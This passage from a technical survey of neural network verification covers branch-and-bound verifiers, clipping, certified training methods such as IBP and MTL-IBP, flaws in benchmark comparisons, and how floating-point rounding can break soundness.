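The table shows how many properties each method proved. The solver's cuts account for most of the improvement on oval22, where the networks are small. They don't help on the other two benchmarks, whose networks have 14 to 32 million parameters, but BICCOS does. On one convolutional CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy rose from 47.5% with β-CROWN to 54.5% with BICCOS. The upper limit is 65%.

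The ablation by Zhou and colleagues doesn't support their claim that the search over several trees accounts for a significant part of the improvement. Adding this search to the basic version raised the result by half a percentage point on two of the ten test sets, lowered it on four and made no difference on the other four.

### Conflict learning in NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT applies techniques from logic solvers to the same problem. It gives each unstable neuron a true-or-false variable and uses bound propagation to check whether a partial assignment can still contain a counterexample. If it can't, the solver learns a clause that forbids the combination of values that ruled one out.

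Suppose that neurons 1 and 3 cannot both be off. NeuralSAT records this as "1 is on or 3 is on", and BICCOS records it as δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1. The two are equivalent, but the solvers use them differently. Once a split turns one of the neurons off, NeuralSAT can infer from the clause that the other is on, without computing a new bound. The inequality can also tighten the relaxation when neither neuron has been split, because it restricts fractional values of δ. Zhou and colleagues add that conflict learning works only on the true-or-false variables, so, unlike BICCOS, it can't use bound propagation to shorten a clause. They also note that learned conflicts translate directly into cuts, so a verifier could use both.

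*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) combines the two approaches by adding a logic solver to α,β-CROWN. The solver stores implications between neuron states, and a single α-CROWN pass tests what follows from tentatively fixing a neuron's state. On four benchmarks with CIFAR and TinyImageNet networks, the combined system proved more properties in less time on average. The α-CROWN tests took 0.2% to 6% of the running time.

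NeuralSAT came second in the 2025 competition and fourth in 2026, both times behind α,β-CROWN. These results are weak evidence about which approach is better, because the tools differ in much more than how they treat refuted cases.

### Shrinking the cases that remain

Clip-and-Verify, from the α,β-CROWN Team at UIUC, shrinks the region of a case instead of its list of neuron states. It reuses linear bounds to discard inputs that cannot be counterexamples. One version, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box to the smallest one that contains the remaining region. The other, complete clipping, keeps the region's slanted edge and uses it to tighten the bounds of individual neurons.

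The difference matters when the edge runs diagonally. In the case z1 ≤ 0, the constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 0 removes half of N's input square, but the smallest box around the remaining triangle is still the whole square. Relaxed clipping therefore gains nothing. Suppose a later neuron has the linear upper bound x1 + 0.5·x2. Over the square this reaches 1.5. Complete clipping adds the constraint with a multiplier β ≥ 0, and the upper bound becomes

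|1 − β| + |0.5 − β|.

The function's lowest value is 0.5, which is the exact maximum over the triangle. The function is piecewise linear, with kinks at 0.5 and 1, so the program can find the best multiplier by sorting and checking the kinks. With several constraints, the program optimises one multiplier at a time.

In one comparison, this took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU, while a linear-programming solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds and was about as accurate.

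The next table shows the total number of subproblems on three benchmarks, with the total time for the proved properties in brackets. The lsnc benchmark concerns the stability of controllers, and nn4sys concerns networks for databases and video streaming.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142,293,985 (115 s) | 92,402,227 (99 s) | 5,334,421 (84 s) |
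| ACAS Xu | 7,154,387 (281 s) | 3,124,100 (151 s) | 1,533,068 (169 s) |
| nn4sys | 4,440,252 (1,581 s) | 2,691,750 (1,194 s) | 2,141,288 (2,846 s) |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems on lsnc but saved only 27% of the time, because each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys it halved the number of subproblems but still took longer than no clipping. Relaxed clipping was faster on two of the three benchmarks. Clipping works better after a split than before it, because each half can then use its parent's constraint on a smaller box. With relaxed clipping, this change of order alone reduced the number of subproblems on lsnc from 92 million to 66 million.

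On the hardest problems, a run may not finish without the extra work. When verifying the stability of a quadrotor controller, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish within the three-day limit. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours with 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping in 22 hours with 1.1 billion. On a version with a larger region of states, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

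Clipping also helps when the verifier splits neurons, and it combines well with cuts. On CIFAR-100, β-CROWN proved 119 properties, β-CROWN with clipping proved 126, and BICCOS, which adds cuts, proved 131 with clipping. These networks have too many neurons to apply complete clipping to every one, so the verifier uses the BaBSR score to choose which neurons' bounds to tighten.

### Splitting other activation functions

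The obvious place to split a ReLU is at zero, but a curved activation function has no obvious splitting point. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, by Shi, Jin and colleagues, GenBaB therefore has to choose both a neuron and a splitting point s.

When tanh receives values between −2 and 2, the two lines that enclose it are about 0.40 apart. Splitting at 0 reduces this gap to about 0.28 in each half, and further splits narrow it more. How much a split improves the margin depends on the neuron's coefficient, as it does for ReLUs. GenBaB estimates this improvement from linear bounds that the verifier has already computed, so it doesn't need to compute a full new bound for every candidate split.

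Verifiers can also split quantities other than activation functions. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) analyses a controller and the machine it steers as one graph over several time steps. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, can split either a neuron in the controller or the range of a physical state. Splitting a state's range tightens the bounds on the motion that depends on that state.

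### The order of exploration

When the property is false, checking the cases most likely to contain a counterexample first can shorten the search, because the verifier can stop once it finds one. The order makes little difference for a true property unless cases share cuts, since the verifier has to close every case.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, which uses the depth and lower bound of each open case to rank cases by how likely they are to contain a counterexample. A deeper case has less relaxation error, so a negative bound there is more likely to reflect a real violation. In a small example, two cases have bounds of −2 and −1.8. Oliva expands the case with the bound of −2 and finds a counterexample two visits sooner than a search that takes cases in order of arrival.

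This greedy rule can concentrate on the wrong part of the tree. A second version, based on a randomised search method called simulated annealing, sometimes picks less promising cases, but does so less often over time. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues had already ranked cases by a similar measure of importance in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025).

On 690 problems, Oliva was up to 25 times faster than earlier methods for digit classifiers and up to 80 times faster for CIFAR-10. It helped most when a counterexample existed. A verifier that begins with a strong attack has less to gain from this method. In the experiments of *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, α,β-CROWN found all its counterexamples in the initial attack, before any splitting began.

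### Upper bounds and early stopping

A lower bound that stays negative doesn't reveal how far it is from the true minimum. E-Globe, a verifier from Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, also computes an upper bound by solving an exact nonlinear description of the network. Each unstable ReLU becomes

z = p − q, a = p, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, p·q = 0.

The last equation forces p or q to be zero, so a is exactly max(0, z). The solver may stop at a local minimum, but its solution is a real input, so the margin there is a valid upper bound on f\*.

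For P, the input (1, 0) gives an upper bound of 0.5. CROWN's lower bound is −0.5, so f\* lies between −0.5 and 0.5 before the first split. After two splits the lower bound is also 0.5, so the minimum is exactly 0.5. A verifier that only has to give a yes-or-no answer doesn't need the exact minimum. Lu and Kumar point out that it can set the upper bound to zero from the start and discard every case whose lower bound is above zero.

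E-Globe stops when either bound settles the property or when the two bounds are within a chosen distance of each other. Consecutive cases differ in only a few constraints, so the nonlinear solver starts from the previous solution, which can make it up to ten times faster. To choose splits, E-Globe adjusts the FSB scores according to how well each split agrees with the solution's on/off pattern. In tests by its developers, this raised the lower bound faster than plain FSB. They nevertheless classify E-Globe as incomplete.

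In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) trained models to predict from features of a run whether it would time out, and stopped the run early if so. This reduced total running time by 64% on average, with about as many instances certified. A wrong prediction can make the verifier miss a proof or a counterexample, but it cannot produce a false one, because the verifier reports a stopped run as "unknown".

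### Settings and fair comparisons

A modern verifier has settings for all of these choices, and the settings interact. On nn4sys, complete clipping took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping in the same tool, so the tool's rank in a comparison could depend heavily on which setting was used.

Each team in VNN-COMP chooses its own settings. In 2025, teams had to do so before the organisers published the final test sets, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Teams therefore couldn't tune on the exact test instances, but they could still adapt to a type of benchmark. NNV's developers vary the procedure by benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs no tuning. The ranking thus reflects both a tool's algorithms and the skill and effort of the people who configured it. SuperSimple's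 developer cites the difficulty of configuring leading verifiers as one reason for building a simple baseline.

Automated configuration uses a program to try many settings on sample instances and keep the best. Researchers have applied it to verifiers based on mixed-integer programming. For a fair comparison, every tool needs a similar amount of tuning, and the sample instances must be separate from the test set.

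The same method can give different results in two experiments. Zhou and colleagues reported that BICCOS proved 125 properties on CIFAR-100, while the α,β-CROWN Team at UIUC later reported 121. β-CROWN proved 119 in both, so the advantage of BICCOS shrank from six properties to two. Differences of this size are weak evidence that one algorithm is better.

### What to change when a run is slow

The number of unstable neurons, the lowest bound among open cases and the memory in use usually indicate what is wrong.

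- If many neurons are unstable after the first α-CROWN pass, spend more time on the intermediate bounds before splitting. With few inputs, split the inputs. If thousands of neurons remain unstable and L is far below zero, a longer deadline is unlikely to help, and a smaller region or a retrained network is more realistic.
- If the lowest bound hardly rises from round to round, try FSB in place of BaBSR, then cuts or complete clipping, then more iterations per bound. Run a longer attack as well, since the bound also stalls when the property is false.
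- If the number of cases falls but the running time doesn't, the bounds have become too expensive. Use relaxed clipping, or restrict complete clipping to fewer neurons.
- If the GPU runs out of memory, reduce the batch size first. This slows the search but doesn't loosen any bound, and it was the only benchmark-specific change that the developer of Agate, a new entrant in 2026, made for large networks. If one subproblem alone is too big, cheaper intermediate bounds save memory but can be much looser in deep networks. If the list of open cases fills the memory, explore depth-first, which keeps fewer cases open but makes BICCOS's cuts less general.

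## Training networks so that they can be verified

When a verifier can't finish verifying a network, another option is to train a different one for the same task. Certified training adjusts the weights so that the network classifies well and a verifier can prove it robust.

### Why ordinary and adversarial training fall short

Ordinary training optimizes a network's accuracy on the training images but not its behavior on nearby inputs. It therefore tends to leave many neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds relaxation error and another possible split.

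Adversarial training uses an attack, usually PGD, to find a harmful version of each training image and trains the network on it. The resulting networks resist attacks but are still hard to verify. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network with over 10 million parameters, this way on CIFAR-10. At ε = 2/255, 72.4% of the test images withstood a strong attack, but the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are a small sample, but the result was the same for two adversarial methods on three datasets. Smaller adversarially trained networks can be easier to verify, as β-CROWN's results on one of them showed.

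A variant of the example network shows what adversarial training misses. Give x2 an adjustable weight v between 0 and 1:

N_v = ReLU(x1 + v·x2) + ReLU(x1 − v·x2).

With v = 1, this network is N. Its maximum output is 2 for every v, so an attack on P, the claim that the output is at most 2.5, always finds a smallest margin of 0.5. Training on that attack therefore gives no reason to change v. IBP bounds each pre-activation between −(1 + v) and 1 + v, so its lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − 2v. This bound is −1.5 for N, but it rises to 0.1 at v = 0.2, which proves P.

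Training that raises the IBP bound therefore pushes v towards 0. At v = 0 the output no longer depends on x2, which makes the network easier to verify but less accurate if the task requires x2.

### The certified-training objective

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the margins fⱼ between the correct class and its rivals:

J(f) = log(1 + Σ exp(−fⱼ)).

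The loss falls whenever a margin rises. For robustness, one would like to choose the weights that minimise the average, over the training images, of

max J(f(x)) for x in the box around the image.

Finding this maximum exactly is as hard as exact verification. An attack gives a lower bound on it, J_adv, because the attacked image is one point in the box. Certified training instead computes a lower bound Lⱼ on every margin and inserts these bounds into the loss:

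J_ver = log(1 + Σ exp(−Lⱼ)).

No input in the box can have a higher loss than J_ver. Certified training adjusts the weights using the gradient of J_ver, much as α-CROWN adjusts slopes using the gradient of a bound. If J_ver falls below log 2, about 0.69, then every Lⱼ must be positive, so the loss value is enough to prove robustness around that training image.

Suppose the margin of P were the only margin of a classifier. The worst-case loss of N would then be log(1 + e^−0.5), or 0.47, and an attack would find it. IBP's bound of −1.5 on the margin gives a loss of 1.70. Most of the difference comes from the looseness of IBP, and training can reduce it by lowering v without changing the worst case.

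### IBP training and its schedule

Mirman et al. and Gowal et al. introduced training with interval bounds in 2018. Each batch takes about twice as long as in ordinary training because the program passes both a lower and an upper bound through the network.

The difficulty is getting started. In an untrained network the intervals widen from layer to layer, so J_ver is enormous. The quickest way to reduce it is to switch neurons off, and a neuron that is off for every image rarely recovers. Training therefore follows a schedule:

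1. In the warm-up, train for a few epochs (passes through the training data) with the ordinary loss.
2. In the ramp-up, raise ε gradually from 0 to its target. Recent work raises it exponentially for the first quarter of this phase and linearly afterwards.
3. During the ramp-up, minimise κ·J_clean + (1 − κ)·J_ver, where J_clean is the loss on the unchanged image, and lower κ from 1 to 0.
4. Continue at the full ε, and reduce the step size towards the end.

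The first version needed hundreds of epochs to ramp up ε. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened this ramp-up with smaller initial weights, a penalty that stabilises the early bounds, and batch normalisation, which rescales the values entering each ReLU. For TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, Mao and colleagues raised ε over 80 epochs and trained for about 160 in total.

The resulting networks are easy to verify. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, an IBP-trained CNN7 had at most 1.3% unstable neurons. IBP alone certified 54.2% of the test images, complete verification certified 56.0%, and 56.1% withstood an attack, so almost no image remained undecided. But the network classified only 67.5% of unchanged images correctly, compared with 91.3% after ordinary training.

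### CROWN-IBP

CROWN-IBP, from 2020, uses IBP for the intermediate bounds and one backward CROWN pass for the margins, which avoids most of CROWN's computation. On N_v, CROWN's lower bound is 0.5 − v instead of 0.5 − 2v, so training pushes v down less strongly and can stop at a larger value.

With 200 classes, the backward pass would have to bound 199 margins for every image. Loss fusion bounds the loss instead, so a single pass is enough, and training takes about four times as long as ordinary training. In the original schedule, the method moves from CROWN's bounds to pure IBP bounds during the ramp-up.

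### Mixing an attack with a bound

IBP overestimates the worst-case loss and an attack underestimates it, so several newer methods train on a loss between the two. This loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the final certificate is still sound because a verifier checks the trained network without relying on the training loss.

SABR, introduced by Müller and colleagues in 2023, runs an attack to find a harmful input, then applies IBP to a small box of radius λε around it, inside the original region. For P, an attack on N might reach (1, 0). With λ = 0.1, the small box has x1 between 0.8 and 1 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1. IBP bounds the output there by 2.2, so the training margin is 0.3, much closer to the true 0.5 than the −1.5 that IBP gives for the whole square.

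TAPS divides the network instead of the input region. IBP computes a box of possible values halfway through the network, and an attack then searches that box for the values that produce the highest loss after the remaining layers. The first step overestimates the loss and the second underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. But TAPS needs a separate attack for every class. In CTBENCH, TAPS training took about 31 hours on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 10 hours for MTL-IBP and 3 for IBP.

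MTL-IBP simply averages the two losses:

J_MTL = w·J_IBP + (1 − w)·J_adv, with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1.

For P on N, w = 0.5 gives a loss of 1.09 and w = 0.01 gives 0.49, close to the attack's 0.47. Even the small weight pushes v down, because the attack term does not depend on v. On CIFAR-10, the best values of w in CTBENCH were 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) calls such losses expressive, meaning that one parameter moves them continuously from the attack's loss to the bound's.

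Certifying networks trained with these methods depends much more on a strong verifier. The table from CTBENCH gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each verifier certified at 2/255. MN-BaB is a branch-and-bound verifier with multi-neuron relaxations.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Certified by IBP | By CROWN-IBP | By MN-BaB | Withstood an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 | 54.2 | 54.6 | 56.0 | 56.1 |
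| CROWN-IBP | 67.6 | 49.9 | 54.9 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| TAPS | 74.4 | 28.2 | 50.1 | 61.3 | 62.6 |
| SABR | 77.9 | 12.1 | 44.8 | 63.6 | 65.6 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 0.6 | 23.3 | 64.4 | 67.7 |

IBP certifies almost nothing on the MTL-IBP network, although it supplied part of the network's training loss. Only 1.5% to 3.4% of the neurons are unstable, however, so branch and bound can finish. A better verifier thus lets training constrain the network less. But certifying the MTL-IBP network on the test set took about 75 hours on one GPU, more than seven times as long as training it.

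For an application that has to certify each new image as it arrives, the IBP-trained network may be the better choice despite its lower accuracy.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

In experiments, training with looser bounds has often worked better than training with tighter ones. Mao, Müller and colleagues, in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, describe training with IBP as consistently better than training with more precise bounds. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training, because a tighter bound is closer to the worst-case loss and one would expect it to be a better training objective.

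One explanation is that tighter bounds can change abruptly as the weights change. CROWN's area rule, for example, switches the slope of a lower line between 0 and 1 when u passes |l|. Both neurons of N have u = |l|, so a tiny change to their biases can switch both slopes and move the bound for the claim N ≥ −0.5 by 2. The gradient does not capture such a jump. IBP uses max(0, l) and max(0, u), which vary continuously with the weights.

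Jovanović and colleagues identified discontinuity and sensitivity in 2022. Sensitivity is how strongly and irregularly the loss responds to changes in the weights. CROWN's upper line has slope u/(u − l), where u and l depend on all the earlier layers. The backward pass multiplies these ratios across layers, so the effect of a gradient step can be far from the effect predicted from the gradient. Lee and colleagues had already pointed to a lack of smoothness in 2021.

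The other explanation is that a bound that is loose on an arbitrary network can be tight on one trained to suit it. In N_v, the true output range is [0, 2] and IBP's is [0, 2 + 2v], so the ratio of the true width to IBP's rises from 0.5 at v = 1 to 1 at v = 0. Researchers measure this effect with propagation tightness, a similar ratio computed after replacing the ReLUs locally with linear functions. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports, in its summary of earlier work, that IBP training raises propagation tightness and training with other relaxations doesn't.

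However, high propagation tightness isn't an advantage in itself. Mao and colleagues found that at small ε, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest propagation tightness, close to 0. They found no such clear pattern at large ε, although the networks trained for large ε all had much tighter IBP bounds. Strong constraints therefore seem necessary for large perturbations but needlessly restrictive for small ones.

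The comparison between IBP and CROWN-IBP fits this account and shows that the paradox does not hold in every setting. In CTBENCH, CROWN-IBP certified fewer images than IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (32.6% against 35.3%), but more at 2/255 (57.1% against 56.0%) and on TinyImageNet at 1/255 (22.1% against 19.8%). Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, later tuned the weight that CROWN-IBP gives to CROWN's bounds at the end of the ramp-up. On CIFAR-10, a high weight worked best at 2/255, while a weight near zero was essential at 8/255. So a tighter bound can help training when the perturbation is small, at least if IBP still supplies the intermediate bounds.

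### Certified accuracies in 2025–26

The table lists strong results for CNN7 from CTBENCH (ICML 2025) and from the study by Kaulen and colleagues (ICML 2026). Accuracies are percentages of test images, and the time limit applies to each image.

| Dataset and ε | Training | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier and limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.87 | 64.54 | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s | Kaulen and colleagues |
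| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 81.96 | 64.11 | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 35.41 | MN-BaB, 1,000 s | Mao and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 50.98 | 35.35 | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s | Kaulen and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.75 | 30.67 | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s | Kaulen and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 42.10 | 27.42 | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s | Kaulen and colleagues |

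Ordinary training of the same architecture reaches a standard accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet. Even for a perturbation as small as 2/255, which is two brightness steps per colour channel, about a third of the CIFAR-10 images have no certificate.

Melis and colleagues report slightly higher certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a method called AD-CERT: 65.08% at 2/255 (with a standard accuracy of 79.21%) and 35.84% at 8/255 (with a standard accuracy of 53.69%). AD-CERT uses a second network, the teacher, that has already gone through adversarial training. It keeps the IBP term of MTL-IBP but replaces the attack term with a measure of how far the new network's class probabilities on the attacked image differ from the teacher's on the unchanged image.

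De Palma's method, CC-Dist, also learns from an adversarially trained teacher but compares the values entering the last layer instead of the class probabilities. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, it certified 64.60% of images at 2/255 with a standard accuracy of 81.55%. It was more accurate than AD-CERT on unchanged images but certified slightly fewer.

### What was wrong with earlier comparisons

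Differences of half a percentage point mean little in this field, because the standard deviation reached 0.5 points when Kaulen and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds.

Earlier papers often copied the results for competing methods from the original publications, even when the training schedule, the verifier and the time limit differed. They also tuned their own method more carefully than the older ones. Mao and colleagues note that published results were often the best of three runs, and they found errors in how several programs handled batch normalisation. One error caused parts of a training batch to use the wrong statistics, and another changed the statistics between the attack and the loss computation.

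CTBENCH implemented all the methods in one program and tuned each of them. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, the certified accuracy of IBP rose from the published 93.10% to 93.80%. The new program reached 93.18% with the published settings, so most of this improvement came from tuning. In the published results, the best recent method left about 8% fewer images without a certificate than IBP did. When both methods were run in the new program and tuned, the difference was about 2.5%.

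Kaulen and colleagues accept this criticism but argue that CTBENCH also has a flaw. It reports one network per method, selected for certified accuracy alone, although most methods can trade certified accuracy for standard accuracy. The ranking therefore depends on the trade-off each researcher chose. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks for which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. They ran 300 training trials per method and benchmark, used quick bounds to compare the resulting networks, and ran α,β-CROWN only on the best candidates.

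The older methods again performed better than earlier results had suggested. For CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CTBENCH had reported 67.6% standard accuracy and 57.1% certified accuracy, while the new search found a network with 76.3% and 60.9%. One reason was that later work had dropped the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified loss, a shift that proved important for both IBP and CROWN-IBP.

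At 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 1/255 on TinyImageNet, only SABR and MTL-IBP contributed to the combined front. SABR was better for high standard accuracy, and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contributed and the differences were modest, so someone who needs robustness to larger changes could reasonably start with plain IBP, which takes the least computation to train.

A more basic problem with almost all of these numbers, including those in the table above, is that researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the same test images that they use for the final result. Kaulen and colleagues did so too, to keep their results comparable, and then repeated the search for CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. At 2/255, every front was worse than the one tuned on the test set, and at 8/255 nearly all of the networks were worse.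 Training on fewer images may explain part of this drop, but the published accuracies are probably too optimistic for new images.

Long time limits, however, bring little benefit for the computing time they use. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, reducing the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut the total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours and left the final Pareto front unchanged. Certified networks can still be demanding test cases for verifiers, and Ladner and colleagues report that VNN-COMP 2026 had a benchmark devoted to them.

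### Randomised smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks

Two other approaches certify robustness without following bounds through every neuron, and both work best for the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the change. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the true share of noisy copies that receive this answer is at least p > ½, the basic method guarantees the answer within an ℓ2 distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Sampling can only estimate p, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and it applies to the majority vote rather than a single run of the network. The method works with any classifier but needs many runs per image. The strongest versions also use a diffusion model, and *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in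 Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that they are 9 to 12 times slower than its own alternative. A Lipschitz-bounded network limits how much a margin can change per unit of input change. If the limit is K and the margin at the image exceeds Kε, the answer cannot change within distance ε. This guarantee is deterministic and takes a single run, but training has to keep K small, which restricts the functions the network can learn. Neither approach is well suited to ℓ∞. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the smallest ℓ2 ball that contains an ℓ∞ box of radius 8/255 has radius 1.74 and extends far beyond the box in most directions. In a comparison by Mao and colleagues, the best smoothed classifier certified 52.0% of the images at 2/255 and 14.6% at 8/255, compared with 64.4% and 35.4% for MTL-IBP. For ℓ2 the advantage is reversed, because bound propagation has no good way to follow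 an ℓ2 ball through the layers of a large network.

### Is the loss of accuracy fundamental?

Certified networks classify unchanged images much less accurately than ordinary ones. Either robustness itself requires this loss of accuracy, or current training methods and verifiers cause it. Results from CTBENCH on CIFAR-10 help to distinguish between these explanations. EDAC is an improved form of adversarial training.

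| Training | Standard accuracy (2/255) | Withstood an attack (2/255) | Standard accuracy (8/255) | Withstood an attack (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3 | – | 91.3 | – |
| PGD | 88.7 | 72.4 | 78.7 | 35.9 |
| EDAC | 89.2 | 72.4 | 79.0 | 42.5 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 67.7 | 54.3 | 36.0 |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while MTL-IBP lowers it by 12 points. At 8/255, networks trained with PGD and MTL-IBP withstand attacks on about the same number of images, but the PGD network's standard accuracy is 24 points higher. If the attack results reflect true robustness, most of the drop in accuracy comes from making the network verifiable.

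The dispute depends mainly on that condition, because no verifier can yet determine on how many images the PGD networks are truly robust. If stronger attacks broke many more of these images, the comparison would be weaker evidence of what networks lose when they are trained to be verifiable. There is far less uncertainty about the certified networks. On the MTL-IBP network at 8/255, 35.4% of the images have a proof and 36.0% withstood the attack, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.6 points. Better verifiers can raise certified accuracy substantially only if they also make it possible to train less constrained networks.

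Tsipras and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds in 2019 that robustness may be at odds with accuracy, because a pattern that helps classification on average may be easy to disturb. The drop of about 12 points in standard accuracy after adversarial training at 8/255 is consistent with this view. But the loss varies by task. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP reaches a standard accuracy of 99.2%, compared with 99.5% after ordinary training, and certifies 98.4% of the images.

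If an accurate and robust classifier exists, the approximation result for IBP described earlier implies that IBP can verify a close approximation of it, so a network can in principle be both accurate and verifiable. The result doesn't guarantee that such a network would be of practical size or that training would find it.

Recent progress at small ε suggests that training methods have been limiting accuracy. On TinyImageNet, better tuning alone raised SABR from the 30.6% standard and 21.0% certified accuracy in CTBENCH to 42.1% and 27.4%. Both accuracies rose, so the earlier network was not at a fundamental limit. Using an adversarially trained teacher has brought further gains, and De Palma found that the new network learns from the teacher while far surpassing it in certified robustness.

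At ε = 8/255, the evidence is more mixed. Certified accuracy has hardly changed since the early IBP results. Strong constraints may also help in themselves at this ε, since *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that pure IBP training resisted attacks better than a strong PGD baseline at large ε on CIFAR-10.

Different methods also fail on the same images. When Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks at 8/255, 5,206 of the 10,000 test images were not certified for any of them. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 766. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are inherently difficult. But all six networks had the same architecture and were trained with IBP, so the shared failures could also come from the method. A network trained without IBP that certified many of those 5,206 images would be strong evidence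 against a fundamental limit.

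## Checking that a verifier's answer is correct

The soundness arguments so far assume exact arithmetic and a program that implements the mathematics correctly. In practice, verifiers round most of the numbers they compute, and their code can contain bugs. The network in use may also compute slightly different values from the network the verifier analyzed. Running the network on a false counterexample exposes the error, but a false proof can look the same as a valid one.

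### How rounding can flip the sign of a margin

Neural-network software commonly uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant decimal digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring numbers are about 1.19·10⁻⁷ apart, and the computer normally rounds each result to the nearest one. Suppose that a margin is the sum of five terms:

f = 1 + 5·10⁻⁸ + 5·10⁻⁸ − 1 − 8·10⁻⁸.

The exact value is 2·10⁻⁸, so the property holds. The computed value depends on the order of the additions.

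| Order | Running total | Computed margin |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 1, 1, 1, 0 | −8·10⁻⁸ |
| The two terms of 5·10⁻⁸ first | 10⁻⁷, 1 + 1.19·10⁻⁷, 1.19·10⁻⁷ | +3.9·10⁻⁸ |

In the first row, each 5·10⁻⁸ is less than half the spacing between neighbouring floating-point numbers, so adding it to 1 changes nothing. Reversing every sign makes the exact margin −2·10⁻⁸, but adding from left to right gives +8·10⁻⁸. A verifier that computed its lower bound this way would report a false property as proved.

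Rounding errors this small rarely matter. P, the claim that N ≤ 2.5, has a minimum margin of 0.5, which is millions of times larger. Rounding errors are more likely to cause wrong answers in complete verifiers than in incomplete ones, because complete verifiers keep splitting until the bound is tight and can therefore prove properties whose margin is barely positive. An incomplete verifier's bound usually lies well below the true minimum, so some rounding error still leaves it below that minimum.

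### What Reluplex did about rounding

General-purpose logic solvers typically avoid the problem by computing with exact fractions. Reluplex, the simplex-based solver described earlier, can need millions of pivots on a large network, and each one multiplies and divides numbers that would be unwieldy as fractions. Katz and colleagues put the cost of exact arithmetic at a factor of ten or more, and partly blamed it for the poor results of the logic solvers in their comparison. They used 64-bit numbers instead, with three safeguards:

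1. Reluplex tries to avoid pivots that divide by extremely small numbers. If a coefficient should be zero but rounding has left 10⁻¹², dividing by it turns a tiny error into a huge one.
2. After every 5,000 pivots, it puts the current values of the non-basic variables into the original equations, recalculates the basic variables, and adds up the differences from their stored values.
3. If the total exceeds 10⁻⁶, it rebuilds the tableau from the original equations. The rebuild also rounds, but it usually takes far fewer pivots than the search did, so less error accumulates.

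Most of the experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer, but these safeguards don't guarantee soundness, which Katz and colleagues left as a future goal. One gap is that the check compares the current values of variables, whereas an "unsat" answer depends on the limits the solver has derived for them. If rounding makes a limit slightly too tight, the solver may rule out a case that contains a counterexample, and the check may not detect the error.

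### Exact proofs and deployed networks

Even a verifier that never rounds proves a statement about the network's exact function, but the deployed network rounds. In the five-term example, a verifier can correctly prove that f is positive in exact arithmetic, yet a device that adds the terms from left to right computes −8·10⁻⁸ and chooses the wrong class. Parallel hardware may add the terms in a different order from one run to the next.

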